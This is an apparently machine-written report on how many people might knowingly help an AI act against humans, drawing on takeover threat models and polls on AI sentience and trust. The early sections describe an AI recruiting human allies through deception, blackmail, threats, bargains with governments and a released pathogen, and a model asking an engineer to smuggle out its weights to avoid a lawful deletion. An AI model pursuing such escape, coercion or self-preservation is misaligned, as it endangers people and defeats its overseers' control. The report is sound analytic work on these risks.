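# How many people would knowingly side with an AI against other humans?

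## Who is being counted, and why the number is disputed

Writers on AI safety have long discussed how an advanced AI system might escape its operators' control and act against people. Such a system would start out as software, with no body, premises or legal identity, and many accounts give it human helpers. Some of these helpers are tricked or paid. Others knowingly side with the AI because they think it is in the right. Nobody has measured how many people would do that. The evidence is indirect and comes from polls on machine sentience and trust in AI, experiments that set an AI's interests against a person's, the history of fringe movements and wartime collaborators, and the behavior of people already attached to chatbots.

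The count covers committed followers, meaning people who know they are dealing with an AI, know it is acting against human interests or lawful human authority, and help it out of conviction. Most of the helpers in the published scenarios don't meet at least one of these three conditions.

### Followers, dupes, hirelings and campaigners

Suppose an office manager rents server space for a client she believes is a small trading firm but is actually an AI. She has helped the AI unknowingly, so she is not a follower. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has analyzed how an AI takeover might happen, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that an AI could get help this way, by contacting people electronically and hiring them, including criminals, under false pretenses.

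A courier who knows the client is an AI and carries its parcels only for the fee has the knowledge that the definition requires but not the conviction. The same is true of a minister who gives in because the AI has shown that it can have him killed, a threat that Shulman also discusses. A rough test of conviction is whether the person would carry on if the money or the threat went away. The answer will not always be clear, since people who take money from a cause often believe in it too.

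Lawful campaigners fall outside the definition for a different reason. Someone who petitions a legislature to protect AI systems from mistreatment is acting through lawful authority, and their campaign doesn't depend on an AI defying anyone. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, support AI rights while keeping human control, arguing that courts could one day recognise some AI systems as persons and still require them to have an off switch. A low opinion of human rulers isn't allegiance to an AI either. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, finds it plausible that a person who seized the world with AI's help would govern worse than an AI that seized it alone, but he regards both as dangers to avoid.

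### The engineer who saves the weights

An engineer whose company plans to delete an old model is harder to classify. She has come to think that the model has experiences. She copies its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, to a private drive, and she believes this leaves no human worse off. She knows the model is an AI and nobody is paying her, so whether she counts as siding with an AI against humans depends on whether the AI is acting against human interests or lawful authority, and whether she knows that it is.

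If the model has done nothing and its deletion is routine, no AI is acting against anyone. The engineer is then a sympathiser who has broken her contract and probably the law, more like someone who takes a dog from a laboratory than a partisan. But if the company lawfully ordered the deletion and the model then asked her to smuggle it out, the model is acting against lawful authority. If she knew of the order, she counts as a committed follower, whatever she believes about harm.

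That result may seem harsh. It follows from the words "or lawful human authority", which cover much conduct that endangers nobody. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI much more narrowly, as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. More people would presumably rescue a condemned chatbot than help such a system, so an estimate must state which of these people it counts.

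The number of such rescuers also depends on what companies do with old models. Alexander and Simon distinguish permanent deletion from reversible suspension, which stores a system's weights and state. On their reading, the law would permit suspension in almost every situation where safety was at stake, even for an AI with a right to continued existence. If a company archived its retired models, the engineer would have little reason to rescue them.

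### From belief to action

Four steps lead from an idea about AI to an act on its behalf. A person may believe, for instance, that a chatbot is sentient or that it makes better decisions than officials do. They may then feel sympathy or trust. They may say in a survey that they would help an AI in some situation, which this report calls stated willingness. Finally, they may act. A sympathiser has the favourable belief or attitude but has not acted on it. The conversion rate is the share of a cause's sympathisers who make sacrifices or break the law for it.

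Most of the available numbers concern the early steps. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, found that nearly four in ten US adults favour legal rights for a conscious AI system, according to a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης μίλησε για τον μεγαλύτερο φόβο του* (2026). The poll measured attitudes toward a hypothetical machine, not how many of those adults would break a law for a real one.

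A person can also reach a later step without passing through the earlier ones. A man who hates humankind might help an AI he believes is an unfeeling instrument, and a count of people who think machines can suffer would not include him.

### Could an AI find allies, and would it need them?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could recruit human allies. The AIs in his example are no smarter than people, but there are several hundred million of them, because the computing power that trained the first one could run that many copies for about a year. People could still unplug their servers, so the AIs need a safe site. Human allies could rent servers and acquire land in their own names, so that the site would officially be human property. Karnofsky writes that the AIs could win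 such allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, but also through genuine promises to treat their helpers better once the AIs are in charge, as they expect to be.

Few of the people on that list are committed followers. Deceived helpers don't know they are siding with an AI against other humans, and threatened ones act out of fear rather than conviction. Someone who accepts the promise knows what he is doing, but he may be helping only because he expects the AI to win.

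Shulman makes a similar argument. He told Patel that an AI could bargain with human factions, especially countries that had fallen behind in the technology, by offering them the means to catch up in return for infrastructure. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, a precedent he credits to an OpenAI employee. Very small bands of Spaniards with better weapons formed the core of a coalition of local groups who resented Aztec rule. Locals made up the overwhelming majority of the army that overthrew the empire, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them afterwards. These allies had their own quarrels with the Aztecs and didn't need to believe in the Spanish cause.

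Shulman suggested arguments an AI could use to appeal to people's convictions. It could ask why it should obey officials it had no part in electing, and say that it had nothing against keeping humanity alive. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to take such a bargain. Shulman replied that one might hope so, but that each government would know another might accept. He was more cautious about propaganda, saying that people show a lot of resistance to persuasion.

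Both arguments would therefore hold even if there were no committed followers. Such followers would help without pay and would keep helping after the deception came to light. This is an inference about human nature rather than a finding, but it is the main reason to count them separately from people who are hired or fooled.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, thinks willing helpers would be plentiful but would hardly matter. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* he speaks of the many humans who would be "lined up, cheerful to help", and jokes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot already has its partisans. But he imagines a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, which would find human hands "glacially slow" and want fast machinery of its own. Shulman partly agrees, since an AI that can make its allies stronger needs fewer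 of them. Karnofsky notes that an AI might rent server time without any ally by impersonating a customer.

Another reason for doubt is how rare such people seem to be. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. A host's remark is weak evidence, and the article also describes the subculture around the event as increasingly important. Still, if people who hope for a worthy successor are that rare, those who would help an AI that had turned on humanity ought to be rarer.

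Even a few people siding with an AI could do harm. In the version of Karnofsky's scenario where humans keep AI scarce, the trouble begins when a single system hacks some servers and recruits "a few human allies". The disagreement is over how long an AI would depend on people for physical and legal tasks. A handful of followers in the right positions could matter a great deal if it needed people for years, but the number would make little difference if it could build its own infrastructure almost at once, as Yudkowsky supposes.

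### Which scenario, and which people

No single number answers the question, because the share of people who would help an AI depends on what it asks them to do and how visible the conflict is. Keeping a file on a drive is a smaller request than sabotage. Karnofsky expects that outsiders might see AIs gathering resources and behaving unethically while the full scale of the threat stayed ambiguous. Many people could then help without knowing enough to count as siding with an AI against other humans. If the AIs were openly hostile, helpers could no longer claim ignorance, and most would probably stop helping.

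The number also depends on who seems to be winning. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success. Shulman describes an AI that releases a lethal pathogen and protects those who surrender. Enormous numbers of people might then side with the AI, nearly all of them from fear. A winning AI could therefore have far more helpers than a losing one, with a smaller proportion who believe in its cause.

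The same person can give different answers depending on the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* discusses the disagreement between people who would accept AI successors and people who would not, and its author says he can imagine scenarios that would put him on either side. In the optimistic one, future AIs are much like humans but smarter. A conflict might also have people and AIs on both sides. Someone who joined a government allied with a rogue AI would be helping an AI against other humans while also fighting an ordinary war.

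The answer depends as much on the population as on the scenario. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion. If one in a million of them were a committed follower, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be 5,000 followers. A company with 5,000 employees typical of that population would have about a 1 in 200 chance of employing any. But employees of AI companies are not typical. They may feel closer to the systems they build, or they may be harder to win over because they know how the systems work. Users of a companion chatbot are also self-selected. A rate measured in one of these groups therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another. Influence also varies with access, and one insider who can reach a model's weights may matter more than thousands of admirers without that access.

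The number is useful to people who guard those weights, and it also bears on the dispute over AI rights. In the interview reported by To Vima, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said that demanding rights for AI would be a huge mistake because rights could forbid us to switch the systems off. He worries that people will make bad decisions because they feel they are talking to someone with a personality and goals. Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute responded that humans could not live safely alongside digital minds by controlling and coercing them. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that "a surprising number of people on X" wanted to take AI rights seriously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). Replies to a provocative essay on social media are weak evidence of how many people hold a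 view, and even weaker evidence of what those people would do about it.

### Cosmists, Terrans and a show of hands

The idea that people might divide over AI predates chatbots. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who has since retired, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) that twenty-first-century politics might centre on which species should be dominant. He gave the name Cosmists to people who want to build "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence, and Terrans to those who want to stop them. Both names were public by August 1997, when Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* summarised an interview that de Garis had given to Wired. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis added a third camp, the Cyborgs, who would rather become artilects themselves, and forecast a war late in this century that would kill billions.

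Part of this has happened. Whether to build such machines is now an ordinary political question, and the Los Angeles Times reports on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence. But a Cosmist is someone who would take the risk of building the machine, which is much less than joining it once it has turned hostile. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis called himself both Cosmist and Terran. He wrote that human extinction would be a lesser tragedy to him than never seeing the artilects born. Few sympathisers could go further in belief, yet he was raising the alarm so that people could prevent the artilects' birth if they chose.

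*The Memetics of AI Successionism* makes a newer forecast of the same kind. It argues that thinking about AI risk is painful, so ideologies will spread that relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This would increase the number of sympathisers, but the paper does not estimate what share of them would act.

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. The result was typically somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40. Pollsters would put little weight on these votes because the voters had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines and had just heard it. Many better surveys also rely on people who chose to take part. They use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for payment. Pollsters can adjust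 a panel's answers for age or education, but they cannot fully correct for whatever made those people sign up. A probability sample instead draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a register of addresses, so its results can stand for that population.

The margin of error is how far a random sample's result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, it is about three percentage points either way for a sample of 1,000 people from an evenly divided public. For 100 people it is about ten points, so the results from audiences of that size could have varied between 40 and 60 per cent by chance. The margin does not cover errors from people who misread the question or answer it as a joke, and for a very rare view those errors can exceed the true share of people who hold it.

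## Surveys on whether AI is sentient and deserves moral concern

Researchers have asked the public whether any existing AI is sentient and how people should treat one that is. These polls cover belief and sympathy, the first two of the four steps from an idea to an act. Depending on the survey, between about a tenth and two-thirds of respondents attribute some inner life to today's AI. Most of that spread seems to come from how researchers worded the question, which answers they counted as a yes, and which panels they used.

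Sentience usually means the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Consciousness is broader and covers any subjective experience. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) gives the example of seeing a white wall, which is an experience even if it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Peters notes that people often conflate the two concepts, so a poll about one probably also measures opinions about the other.

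### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute's figure of nearly four in ten adults in favour of legal rights comes from its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) describe the first three waves in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. They questioned 1,232 US adults in late 2021 and put the same questions to 1,169 others in April and May 2023. That summer, they asked 1,099 people a different set of questions as a supplement. Nobody could take part twice, so each wave sampled different people.

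The respondents came from commercial panels run by Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other firms. The researchers balanced each sample against the census for age, gender, race, income and education, and then weighted the answers by raking. This method adjusts respondents' weights until the sample has the right mix of ages, does the same for gender, income and so on, and repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match at once. Anthis and colleagues call the result nationally representative. It matches the nation on those characteristics, but it is still an opt-in sample. An item midway through the survey told people to choose "Agree" if they had read it, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed checks like this.

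Respondents saw definitions at the start and again on every page that used the terms. Sentience was "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". "Robots/AIs" covered any intelligent entity built by humans, including robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains, so a respondent who said that some existing AI is sentient may not have meant a chatbot. In the supplement, people gave large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, an average of 31.9 out of 100 for having feelings. AIs in general had scored 36.5 a few weeks earlier.

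In 2023, 18.8 per cent of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2 per cent said that none was, and 39.0 per cent were not sure. The share saying yes had been about 18 per cent in 2021. It did not change detectably between the two surveys, although in that time a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, lost his job after insisting that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a share of 17 per cent in a new sample of 1,099 adults in late 2024.

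A differently worded question gave nearly the same result. When Anthis and colleagues asked in 2023 how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, 20.0 per cent of respondents answered that it already was. The often-repeated "one in five" matches the results of both questions.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review of the field, describes a public increasingly ready to see current technology as conscious. The average AIMS ratings fit that description. The score for having feelings, for instance, rose from 33.7 in 2021 to 36.5 in 2023. The share answering yes did not grow, although samples of this size would only reveal a change of about three percentage points or more. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025 but gives no figures from it. The 17 per cent figure is now almost two years old, and chatbots have changed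 a great deal since.

### What people would grant a sentient AI

In the main wave of 2023, people said how much they agreed with a long list of statements about the treatment of sentient AIs, including the one about legal rights. In the supplement, a different sample responded to ten of the same statements with the word "sentient" removed. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

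| Statement, in paraphrase | Sentient AIs | All AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | about 76 | 60.7 |
| They deserve respect | 71.1 | 55.7 |
| Damaging them physically without consent is wrong | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| I support welfare standards for them | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Governments and companies should fund research that protects them | 52.0 | 41.8 |
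| Reprogramming them without consent is wrong | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| They belong in the moral circle | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| I support granting them legal rights | 37.7 | 26.8 |
| I would consider joining a public demonstration against their mistreatment | 35.6 | 29.3 |

Agreement falls by more than half between the top and the bottom of the list. Most people say that cruelty to AIs is wrong, fewer want public money or laws to support that principle, and barely a third would consider giving up an afternoon for it. An earlier study by Lima and colleagues, summarised by Anthis and colleagues, found a similar pattern among online workers, who tended to reject most of the rights it listed for AI but accepted protection from cruel treatment. The money or effort each item requires doesn't fully explain the order, though. Including AIs in the moral circle requires neither, yet it drew less support than funding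 research, possibly because the phrase means little to most people.

The percentages overstate support because they exclude people who chose "no opinion" and count "somewhat agree" as agreement. As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of respondents had no opinion about legal rights, 37.7 per cent of the rest would be about 30 per cent of all respondents.

Respondents also didn't have to act on their answers. Someone who would "consider" joining a demonstration has not promised to go, and a later section covers what supporters of AI have actually turned out for. Spence and colleagues came slightly closer to measuring behaviour in an experiment that Anthis and colleagues also describe. They showed 167 undergraduates a video in which either a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition for robot rights. Forty-six per cent said they would sign, and it made no difference who asked. The experiment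 still measured only whether students said they would do something as small as signing a petition.

The item on reprogramming may be more useful than the one on legal rights for estimating the number of committed followers, because the operators of an AI that had escaped their control would probably try to retrain it. Of those with an opinion, 45.2 per cent think it wrong to reprogram a sentient AI without its consent. But the statement did not suggest that the AI was dangerous or that anyone would be harmed if it kept its programming. Some of these people would presumably change their answer if they knew the AI was dangerous.

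How much moral concern people think they should show an AI also depends on what kind it is. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.43 to exact digital copies of human brains and 3.34 to human-like companion robots. "Complex language algorithms" got 2.90, less than the 3.02 for AI personal assistants, though a language algorithm may run the assistant. An escaped AI would be closer to the algorithm than to the robot, but it might get more sympathy if people knew it as a companion with a name and a voice.

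### The same questions on another panel

In late 2024 the AIMS researchers also gave their survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, an online platform that recruits paid participants for studies. They used its "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Only 11 per cent said that a sentient AI already existed, compared with 17 per cent of the main sample. Chance alone would rarely produce this six-point gap, since the margin of error on the difference is about three points. Pauketat and colleagues found significant differences between the samples on 82 per cent of all items, with the Prolific group generally showing less moral concern for AI and seeing less risk in it.

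The two groups differed in many ways. Sixty-four per cent of the Prolific sample had had a conversation with an AI, against 29 per cent of the main sample. The Prolific participants were also more liberal and less religious, and hardly any had left school without a diploma. These measured differences explained only about 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern. They also failed to explain the gap in the tendency to see a mind in AI. People with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it, so the Prolific group should have scored higher than the main sample, but it scored lower. Something else about the people on each panel must be responsible.

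The main sample, which gave 17 per cent, matches the census more closely than the sample that gave 11 per cent, especially on education and income. But both are opt-in samples, and only a probability sample could show which figure is nearer the truth. Until someone surveys one, a range of about 10 to 20 per cent is a fairer summary of US opinion than any single number, though it assumes that the true share doesn't lie outside both panels' results.

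### Asking for a probability

A yes-or-no question forces people who think AI sentience is conceivable but unlikely to choose between "no" and "not sure". In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for a probability instead. They surveyed 825 US adults on Prolific in May 2024, and some of the respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI with subjective experience already existed. By subjective experience they meant that a system has its own point of view, from which it perceives its surroundings and can have feelings such as pleasure and pain.

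The median answer was 5 per cent, but high answers pulled the mean up to 16 per cent. At least a quarter of the 368 people whose forecasts the researchers analysed gave a probability of zero, and at least a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. The mean is close to the 17 per cent in AIMS only by coincidence, because the mean is an average degree of belief and the AIMS figure is a share of people. If everyone put the chance at 16 per cent, the mean would be 16 per cent even though no one believed that AI is sentient.

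Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Their median estimate was 1 per cent and their mean was 12 per cent. Only 6 per cent of invited researchers took part, although the email mentioned only that the topic concerned AI. The figures give no sign that technical people are more inclined than the public to see experience in current systems, which is relevant to the worry about insiders. But most researchers who publish at conferences don't work on the most advanced models, and Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying the people who do.

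The survey also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Among the public, 91 per cent agreed about animals and nearly as many about the environment, while 49 per cent agreed about business corporations. For AI with subjective experience, 43 per cent agreed and 32 per cent disagreed. Since the question specified that the AI had experiences, doubts about whether machines can feel don't explain the gap between AI and animals. A large part of the public apparently thinks that an AI's experiences would matter less than an animal's, or that protecting them would be dangerous in some way.

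### Where the majorities come from

Some reports give far higher figures. According to the University of Waterloo's news release *Is AI conscious?* (2024), two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. The study behind it, by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, surveyed 300 people in the United States.

Most of the difference comes from how the answers were counted. Colombatto and Fleming asked respondents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, rather than to answer yes or no. In a later experiment with such a scale, described in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, the ends were labelled "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and "clearly has conscious experiences". The two-thirds are everyone who answered above 1, which would include someone who answered 3 because it seemed rash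 to rule the idea out, as well as someone who answered 100.

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues allows a check on this explanation. At least a quarter of their public sample put the probability of current AI experience at zero, and at least half put it at 5 per cent or more. Between a half and three-quarters therefore gave a figure above zero. Counted in Colombatto and Fleming's way, a public with a median estimate of 5 per cent would also produce a majority for AI consciousness, so the two studies agree much more closely than their headline findings suggest.

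Others often drop the qualification when they report the finding. According to the university's title, most people answer yes, and Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes a sample of US residents as ChatGPT users. Even Peters, who later carefully distinguishes belief from mere assertion, first cites the study as showing that a majority claimed ChatGPT was conscious.

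Colombatto and Fleming also found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. This is a correlation, so either may encourage the other. It seems to conflict with the AIMS comparison, in which the Prolific sample had much more experience with AI but contained fewer believers. Both results can be true if heavy users within any one panel are more likely to attribute consciousness to AI, while the panels differ for other reasons. The finding matters here because an AI could reach heavy users most easily.

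The Collective Intelligence Project polled more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds in 2025. Its summary, *How the World Lives with AI*, reports that 36.3 per cent "have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". In the summary's introduction, this becomes the claim that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious.

The original item joins two different experiences with an "or". Someone who described a bad day to a chatbot and got a perceptive reply could truthfully say yes without ever having wondered whether it was conscious. There may be many such people, since 67 per cent of respondents used AI for emotional support at least once a month. An AI can also seem conscious to someone who doesn't believe it is, just as a ventriloquist's dummy can seem alive to an audience in which nobody thinks it is. For these reasons, the share who believe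 that an AI might be conscious could be lower than 36.3 per cent. It could also be higher, because "might be" is such a weak claim that many people who never had either experience would accept it. The figure is close to useless as a measure of belief in AI consciousness, though it does show that many people have found an AI emotionally convincing.

### How belief might change

Current surveys can't show how many people will think AI is sentient in five or ten years. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 23.8 per cent of respondents said AI could never be sentient and another 38.0 per cent were not sure, so a majority could still be persuaded. Among respondents who gave a date for the arrival of sentient AI, the median estimate was five years away.

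Specialists also take the possibility seriously. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a survey by Caviola and Saad of 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting. The specialists' median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that by 2030 somebody will create digital minds, which are roughly computer systems with experiences of their own. Public belief in AI sentience could rise or fall regardless of whether such systems exist. Millions of people might believe that a friendly chatbot with no inner life is sentient, and everyone might overlook a sentient program that runs a warehouse.

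Forecasts of public opinion on this subject have also been inaccurate so far. Before the 2021 wave of AIMS, the researchers invited people from an online forecasting platform to predict the results. The median forecaster expected 24.4 per cent of respondents to support a ban on developing sentient AI, but 57.7 per cent did. Both the forecasters and the research team underestimated how much moral concern people would express. If informed people were that far off about a survey due within months, a forecast of public belief in 2035 should have a very wide margin of error.

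### Concern for AI and loyalty to it

People can want to protect a sentient AI and also want nobody to build one. In the main 2023 wave, 71.1 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 61.5 per cent supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. If much the same people had an opinion on each question, at least about a third of respondents held both views. They may want the ban out of fear for humanity or out of pity for the AIs.

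For legal rights, the same sum comes to just under 100 per cent, so supporters of rights and supporters of the ban could be entirely different people. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) gives some evidence that the two camps do differ. In the supplement, people who were more cautious about AI or saw it as a greater threat tended to show less concern for its treatment. Those who saw more of a mind in language models tended to trust AI more, feel more warmly towards it and fear it less. If surveys can identify the people who might become committed followers, they are probably in this last group.

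In the same supplement, respondents also said whether AIs should be subservient to humans, and their answers had no clear relation to either cluster. People who cared about the treatment of AI were not noticeably more likely to reject human control over it, which suggests that sympathy for AI should not be read as the beginning of disloyalty to humans.

Support for a ban is less solid than the AIMS figures suggest. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should ban AI with subjective experience, 31 per cent of the public agreed and 41 per cent disagreed. Their respondents could choose a neutral answer, which AIMS did not offer. But even among those who took a side, only about 43 per cent were in favour, compared with 57 per cent of the Prolific sample in AIMS half a year later. The remaining difference may come from the wording. Many people have not thought about these questions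 before, so small changes in wording can change their answers.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether an AI with subjective experience should "act freely and not be under the control of others". This comes closer to siding with an AI than anything in the AIMS list. A third of the public agreed and half disagreed. Thirteen per cent of the public, or about 45 of the 340 people who answered, strongly agreed, compared with 9 per cent of AI researchers. But the statement describes an AI that has been given its freedom, presumably lawfully, rather than one that has taken it. In the same set of questions, 77 per cent of the public wanted such an AI to be accountable for its actions, and 85 per cent thought it would have a duty to treat other beings well. An AI that turned on people would therefore violate conditions that many of the public would attach to its freedom.

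People who say that an AI is conscious can be in very different states of mind. Peters lists ten, ranging from pretence to delusion. Some people say it because it seems to be the expected answer, to show loyalty to an online community, or because they enjoy playing along with a companion app. These people don't treat the claim as true when they plan what to do. A person who does believe it may act on it. So may someone in the category Peters calls acceptance, who doubts that the AI is conscious but decides to treat it as though it were, because ignoring its interests might be the worse mistake. The engineer who copies the weights of a model due to be deleted could belong to either group. Researchers can't distinguish any of these people with a survey that offers only "yes", "no" and "not sure". Careless answers and jokes also create false positives.

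Seventeen per cent of US adults is roughly 45 million people. None of these surveys measured what share of them would become committed followers of an AI, so the number could be a few dozen or many thousands. Followers could also come from outside the 45 million. A persuasive AI might win over some of the 38 per cent who were not sure, and other people might take an AI's side without thinking it sentient, for instance because they trust its judgment more than that of the people they elect.

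## Polls on trusting AI more than human institutions

Depending on the poll, between a quarter and a half of respondents have said they would prefer an AI's decisions to those of their elected representatives, or would give an AI some of the powers of government. The most widely quoted figure is higher, but it comes from a misreading of the data.

### The Global Dialogues

That figure comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of surveys that the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2025 with about 1,000 people per round. The recruitment platform Prolific supplies the participants, and *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), an article on its own site, describes the method. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region a quota equal to its share of the world's population. It also balances the sample by sex and country in regions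 where it has plenty of members. In regions with few members, anyone can join until the places run out. Participants then spend about half an hour on the online platform Remesh, where they answer questions, write opinions and vote on other people's. The surveys are conducted in seven languages.

The project calls its sample representative of the globe, but one of its own researchers, Hadfield (2026), describes the method in *The Global Representativeness Index* as purposive sampling, which means that the organisers fill chosen categories instead of drawing people at random. Hadfield compared all seven rounds with population data. The samples matched the world almost perfectly by gender and fairly well by continent. But when country, gender and age are combined, about two-thirds of the sample would have had to fall into different categories to match. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 would have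 missed by about a fifth, because there are so many categories.

Weighting can correct such a mismatch, but it makes the results less precise. Hadfield calculates that an average round, once weighted by country, gender and age, would be only as precise as a random sample of 189 people. That gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points instead of three. Rural people are especially scarce in the samples, and weighting cannot add the views of people who are never online, who presumably don't use chatbots.

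In three rounds between March and August 2025, 38 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The project's summary of the whole year gives 37 per cent. This is the most useful result here because each respondent compared AI with politicians directly. Those who agreed were a minority, although the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* presents their view as something "the global public consistently reported". The article also reports a slight rise from round to round, which samples of this size could easily produce by chance.

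In the Collective Intelligence Project's summary, 55 per cent of participants also trusted chatbots, while about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. The wording may account for part of the gap, because the researchers asked whether chatbots would "act in your best interests" but asked whether companies would "do what is right". A company can serve its customers well while doing wrong elsewhere. The gap matters because an escaped AI would probably defy its maker first, and people who trust chatbots but not the companies behind them might not see much wrong in that.

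### What the 58 per cent means

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* repeated the claim in August 2026. Read literally, it means that 58 per cent of respondents rated their chatbot above their representatives.

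In other accounts, 58 per cent is the share who trust their chatbot, whatever they think of politicians. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same figures, and Banks gives 58 and 30.

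The second reading is almost certainly right. According to the project's description of its method, it asked people how much they trusted or distrusted each actor, then compared the totals. For example, the share who trusted chatbots was 12.45 percentage points higher than the share who trusted faith or community leaders. Somebody seems to have merged two separate results into one sentence, which others then repeated.

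To see why the difference matters, suppose pollsters in each of two towns ask five people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they trust their chatbot and their representatives. The pollsters count a 4 or 5 as trust.

| Respondent | Town A: chatbot | Town A: representatives | Town B: chatbot | Town B: representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
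| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Number who trust | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The bottom row is the same for both towns, but only one person in Town A trusts the chatbot more than the representatives, while all five people in Town B do. A newspaper headline saying "60 per cent trust chatbots more than politicians" would be wrong about both towns.

The same reasoning puts a lower limit on the share of people who trust their chatbot more than officials. If 58 per cent trust their chatbot and 28 per cent trust officials, at least 30 per cent trust the chatbot but not officials, even if everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot. The share could be as high as 100 per cent, because people who trust both or neither may still trust the chatbot more. The headline could therefore be roughly correct by luck. The project has published its raw data, so anyone can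 count how many respondents rated their chatbot higher, but none of these accounts reports that number.

The share who trust their chatbot also varies between accounts. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports 50 per cent across three rounds combined, including the fourth. If the fourth round's figure was 58 per cent, the other two must have averaged about 46. Either opinion swung by 12 points within a few months, which would make this a poor measure of settled attitudes, or one of the published figures is wrong. The share therefore can't be stated more precisely than "about half".

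### Two European polls

Similar headlines appeared before ChatGPT. In January 2019, IE University in Spain surveyed adults in several European countries for its *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019). A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions" about running their country. The question did not mention politicians, but the university announced the result as *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, and the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* repeated the comparison. Someone who wants AI to set interest rates under a minister's supervision could have answered yes without preferring AI to the minister.

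Two years later, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked a more specific question: how respondents would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Sixteen per cent of Europeans were strongly in favour and 35 per cent somewhat in favour. A press release reported the combined 51 per cent under the title *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*. However, the question was about replacing only some members, and with an algorithm that would serve the respondent's interests.

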